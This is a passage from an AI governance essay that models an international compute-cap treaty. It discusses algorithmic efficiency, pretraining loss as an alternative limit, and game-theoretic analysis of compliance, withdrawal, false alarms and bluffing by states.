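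That rate may be too fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many better training methods help much more with a lot of compute. The switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the estimated efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute. Both help more at larger scales, so estimates taken from the largest runs may overstate how quickly capped models would improve. If the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year under a cap, a cap cut to a third each year would be about five times tighter than intended by the fifth year.

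Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the same pattern as moderate evidence that limits on research into training methods would fail without limits on compute. Finke argues that a compute cap alone would not stop progress either, because developers would still find better data and methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict both compute and research, which requires governments to police what researchers study as well as what data centres run.

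Researchers also need compute to find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, halving experimental compute would slow progress by about 27%. The draft agreement does not restrict experiments that each stay under the cap. Limiting the total compute used for experiments would help, but inspectors would have to distinguish experiments from ordinary work for customers.

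### Could another measure replace it?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits for *pretraining loss* and other measures, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called pretraining loss a good candidate for one such measure and quoted a comment that it was much better than compute alone, since more efficient training has driven so much of the recent acceleration.

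Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but warned that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss might therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

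Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work AI does in building new systems. Finke also considers capability-based restrictions, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help, but notes that nobody has a definition that would withstand deliberate gaming.

All these alternatives require access to the model, which is a further difficulty in a treaty between rivals. If a state shut out inspectors, the other side would lose that access immediately but could still estimate how many chips the state had. It seems best to keep the compute cap as the rule that triggers penalties and to test capability at the annual review, where a disappointing or disputed result would do less damage.

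### When compliance pays

State A will keep to the cap if it loses more from the other side's response than it gains by breaking out. Game theorists study this with a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice again and again and remember what happened before. Here each period is one month, and the monthly payoffs to a state are:

- *T* = 5 if it breaks out while the other complies
- *R* = 3 if both comply
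- *P* = 1 if both break out
- 0 if it complies while the other breaks out

Delta (δ) is the weight a state gives to next month's payoffs relative to this month's. If δ is 0.95, a payoff a year away counts 54% as much as the same payoff today. That is quite impatient for a government, but δ also includes the chance that the agreement will end for unrelated reasons.

Suppose the other side takes *k* months to respond to a breach, and after that both states break out for good. A state that always complies receives *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks out receives *T* for *k* months and *P* afterwards, worth

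[*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*] / (1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good when

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

This is Fearon's enforcement condition in monthly steps. With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a state must be more patient when the response takes longer.

| Months before the other side responds (*k*) | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
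| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A lag of four months is plausible for the draft agreement. Inspectors might take a month to find a forbidden run, and the government another month to decide what to do. With 500,000 H100s, State B would then need about two months to train its own model at ten times the cap. At δ = 0.95, State A still complies, and would with any lag up to 13 months.

The value of compliance can also change. If better training methods made the cap too loose to reduce anyone's risk, *R* would fall towards *P*. At δ = 0.95 and a four-month lag, State A would stop complying once *R* fell below about 1.74, which is another reason for the cap to tighten over time.

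### When leaving and coming back pays

That calculation assumes a breach ends the agreement permanently, but a state may plan to return with the model it has trained. Suppose the other side's penalty lasts *m* months, during which both states receive *P*, and then both comply again. The returning state keeps its model, which adds *g* to its payoff in every later month.

Compared with complying throughout, this state gains *T* − *R* for *k* months, then loses *R* − *P* for *m* months, and then gains *g* for good. Adding these up and converting the total to a monthly average, leaving pays if

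(1 − δ^*k*)(*T* − *R*) − δ^*k*(1 − δ^*m*)(*R* − *P*) + δ^(*k*+*m*)*g* > 0.

With δ = 0.95, *k* = 4 and *g* = 0.2, a four-month penalty makes the three terms 0.37, −0.30 and 0.13, so the state gains about 0.20 a month by leaving. A twelve-month penalty makes them 0.37, −0.75 and 0.09, so the state loses about 0.29 a month. At these values, the penalty has to last at least seven months to deter the state from leaving.

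The result is sensitive to *g*, the value of the model. If *g* were zero, a six-month penalty would be enough, but if it were 1, the penalty would have to last 13 months. The rules for models trained outside the agreement work by reducing *g*. Joint custody of the model, for example, might remove most of the gain, though a hidden copy would restore some of it.

The length of the lag matters more than I would be inclined to guess from the payoffs alone.

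If State A kept to the cap during its four months' notice and left its monitors on, State B could prepare its own run and start it on the same day as State A. The lag would be zero, and State A would lose 0.21 a month by leaving, even with a four-month penalty. Enforcing the notice period therefore has nearly as much effect as tripling the penalty.

A long penalty also hurts the state that imposes it. In this model State B loses 2 a month while the penalty lasts, so after a few months it may prefer to forgive State A early. If State A expects to be forgiven after four months, a twelve-month penalty deters it no more than a four-month one. Penalties that hurt the violator more than the enforcer, such as stopping chip deliveries to the violator, are easier to sustain.

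### Penalties when the evidence is uncertain

So far, State B has always known whether State A cheated. Real monitoring produces false alarms. The economics paper *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how an agreement can survive them.

They studied a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that a firm has cheated or only that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces makes more money now but raises the risk of a price war, and the cartel holds when these two effects balance.

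In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they go through with the price war because a firm could safely cheat if the others always excused a low price. No firm gains by holding back its production alone while the rest compete. The price wars hold the cartel together, though an outsider who saw them might conclude that it kept failing.

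The same reasoning applies to an alarm at a data centre. Suppose monitors raise an alarm in a fraction *d* of the months in which a state cheats and a fraction *f* of the months in which it doesn't, and that each alarm brings a penalty of *m* months at the payoff *P*. Cheating for a month then gains *T* − *R* but makes a penalty more likely. Compliance pays if

δ(*d* − *f*)(1 − δ^*m*)(*R* − *P*) / [1 − δ + δ*f*(1 − δ^*m*)] ≥ *T* − *R*.

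With δ = 0.95, *d* = 50% and *f* = 5%, the shortest penalty that deters cheating is three months. Longer penalties also deter it, but they hurt honest states more, because every false alarm triggers a penalty.

| Length of the penalty | Average monthly payoff to an honest state, with 5% false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.76 | 2.95 |
| Twelve months | 2.39 | 2.84 |
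| Permanent | 2.03 | 2.68 |

Without false alarms, the payoff would be 3. An agreement that ended permanently at the first alarm would therefore lose about half of the gain from compliance over mutual breach, even if nobody cheated. Requiring an inspection to confirm each alarm might cut false alarms to 1%. It would also miss some real breaches, but if *d* fell only to 45%, three months would still be enough.

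This seems to conflict with the seven months needed to deter a state from leaving and returning, but here a state that cheats gains for one month and keeps nothing afterwards. Green and Porter mention that a cartel could base the length of its price wars on how far the price had fallen. An AI agreement could similarly impose a short penalty after an unexplained alarm and a much longer one after a confirmed run above the cap.

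The comparison with a cartel has limits. Green and Porter assume a stable industry, which AI is not. Their firms also cannot tell who cheated, so a price war punishes everyone, whereas inspectors could name the state responsible. Most importantly, a price war has no lasting effects, but two states that trained without a cap for three months would both keep their new models. The penalty for an unconfirmed alarm should therefore have only temporary effects, as a pause in chip deliveries would, and should never include permission to exceed the cap.

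### Four moves against the draft

Suppose State A tries four tactics that governments have used in other agreements. In each case δ is 0.95, and gains and losses are monthly averages compared with ordinary compliance.

*State A stops inspections but promises to keep the cap*, as Russia did with New START. State B can't tell whether the promise is true. If it stays in, it receives 3 when State A is honest and 0 when State A cheats. If it ends the agreement, it receives 1. State B should therefore stay in unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above two-thirds. State A can exploit this tolerance. While inspectors were visiting, a breach would have lowered its payoff by 1.26 a month. Without them, State B might need 15 months to find a forbidden run and respond, and with that delay a breach would raise State A's payoff by 0.15.

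The remedy is the rule that a state must switch off any large site it closes to inspectors for more than ten days. State B could then respond if such a site stayed on, without having to find a forbidden run. If it responded within a month, State A would lose 1.80 a month from a secret run. Shared keys would shorten this delay further.

*State A gives notice as a threat.* It doesn't want to leave, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1 a month, but it wants a concession that would move 0.5 a month from State B to itself. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that State B gives in and a 1% chance that the threat escalates and ends the agreement. If State B holds firm, State A cancels the notice on the last day. The threat then raises State A's expected payoff by 0.08 a month, and State A can repeat it as soon as it has cancelled. With these payoffs, bluffing is worthwhile whenever a concession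 is more than four times as likely as a collapse.

A penalty that starts when a state gives notice can make bluffing unprofitable. If losing its vote and chip deliveries lowered State A's payoff by 0.5 in each month of the notice period, the bluff would lose 0.03 a month. Under these assumptions, any monthly penalty above about 0.35 would be enough. A state that expected a concession half the time would still bluff, so the draft also needs to bar states from giving notice again within a year.

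*State A blocks the renewal.* The agreement lapses after five years unless both states extend it, and State A demands the same concession before it will agree. State B would lose 0.5 by giving in and 2 if the agreement lapsed, so it should give in if it thinks a lapse is more than 25% likely. A state that expects no renewal also gains by cheating during the last nine months of the term if the lag is four months, but only during the last two months if the lag is one month.

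Finke warns that AI developers who expect an agreement to expire may also use the remaining time to prepare for larger training runs, and that the end date gives interest groups an obvious moment to lobby. Under automatic continuation, the agreement would stay in force past that date by default, so State B could refuse the demand without risking a lapse. State A could still give notice, but it would face the penalty for doing so.

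*State A leaves and comes back with a new model.* It suspends the cap on the day it gives notice, trains for four months while State B works out its response, then accepts a four-month penalty and returns. As calculated above, State A gains 0.20 a month. A twelve-month penalty would turn that gain into a loss of 0.29. Keeping the cap and the monitors in force during the notice period would turn it into a loss of 0.21 and would harm State B less than the longer penalty.

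| What State A does | Result under the bare draft | Clause that changes the result | Result with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops inspections and promises to keep the cap | A secret breach gains 0.15 a month | A large site closed for more than ten days must switch off | A breach loses 1.80 |
| Gives notice as a threat | The bluff gains 0.07 | Notice costs State A its vote and chip deliveries at once | The bluff loses 0.03 |
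| Blocks renewal at the deadline | State B gives in if a lapse is over 25% likely, and cheating pays in the last nine months | The agreement continues automatically unless a party gives notice | State B can refuse, and there are no final months to exploit |
| Leaves, trains a model and returns | The trip gains 0.20 | The cap and monitoring stay in force during the notice period | The trip loses 0.21 |

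The clauses also depend on one another. Automatic continuation achieves little if State A loses nothing by giving notice, because it can then make the same threat through the withdrawal clause. The notice period protects State B only if State A cannot switch off its monitors. The rule against suspending monitoring therefore supports the other three clauses, and negotiators who could get only one should choose it.

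### What the model leaves out

The calculations above assume that State B, though it may be slow to find a breach, knows what State A wants and how much State A would lose. Real officials have to guess, and they can misread the other government. If there were a 1% chance each month that one side wrongly concluded that the other had broken out, and ended the agreement for good, the agreement would have a 45% chance of ending this way within its five-year term. Temporary penalties would reduce that risk, but only if both governments recognised them as temporary.

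Domestic politics can change how patient a state is. A government that expects to lose office soon may put much less weight on later months, which lowers δ. With a four-month lag, compliance fails when δ falls below 0.84, so a state that complied at 0.95 would break out at 0.8 even if the agreement and the technology stayed the same. If the United States were a party, any five-year agreement would span at least one presidential election. A new president might also value the same outcomes quite differently, as the two US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement suggest.

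A state outside the agreement could weaken it by training ever larger models. Mutual compliance would then be worth less to both members, and each would have a reason to break out once that value fell below about 1.74 a month. If the agreement had several members, each might also hope that another would take on the burden of imposing a penalty. The model doesn't cover coalitions, in which two members might agree to excuse each other's breaches.

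The most serious omission is a decisive lead. The payoffs assume that State A gains 2 a month by breaking out, and that State B can eventually catch up and reduce State A's payoff to 1. If an advanced model could speed up research enough to produce the next one, the gain might be far larger. With a four-month lag, compliance fails when *T* is above about 11.8. If State B could never catch up, and State A stayed at 3 or more whatever State B did, State A would do no better by complying, however patient it was. A penalty after such a run would be useless, so the agreement would have to stop the run from starting or finishing, which no inspector can currently guarantee.
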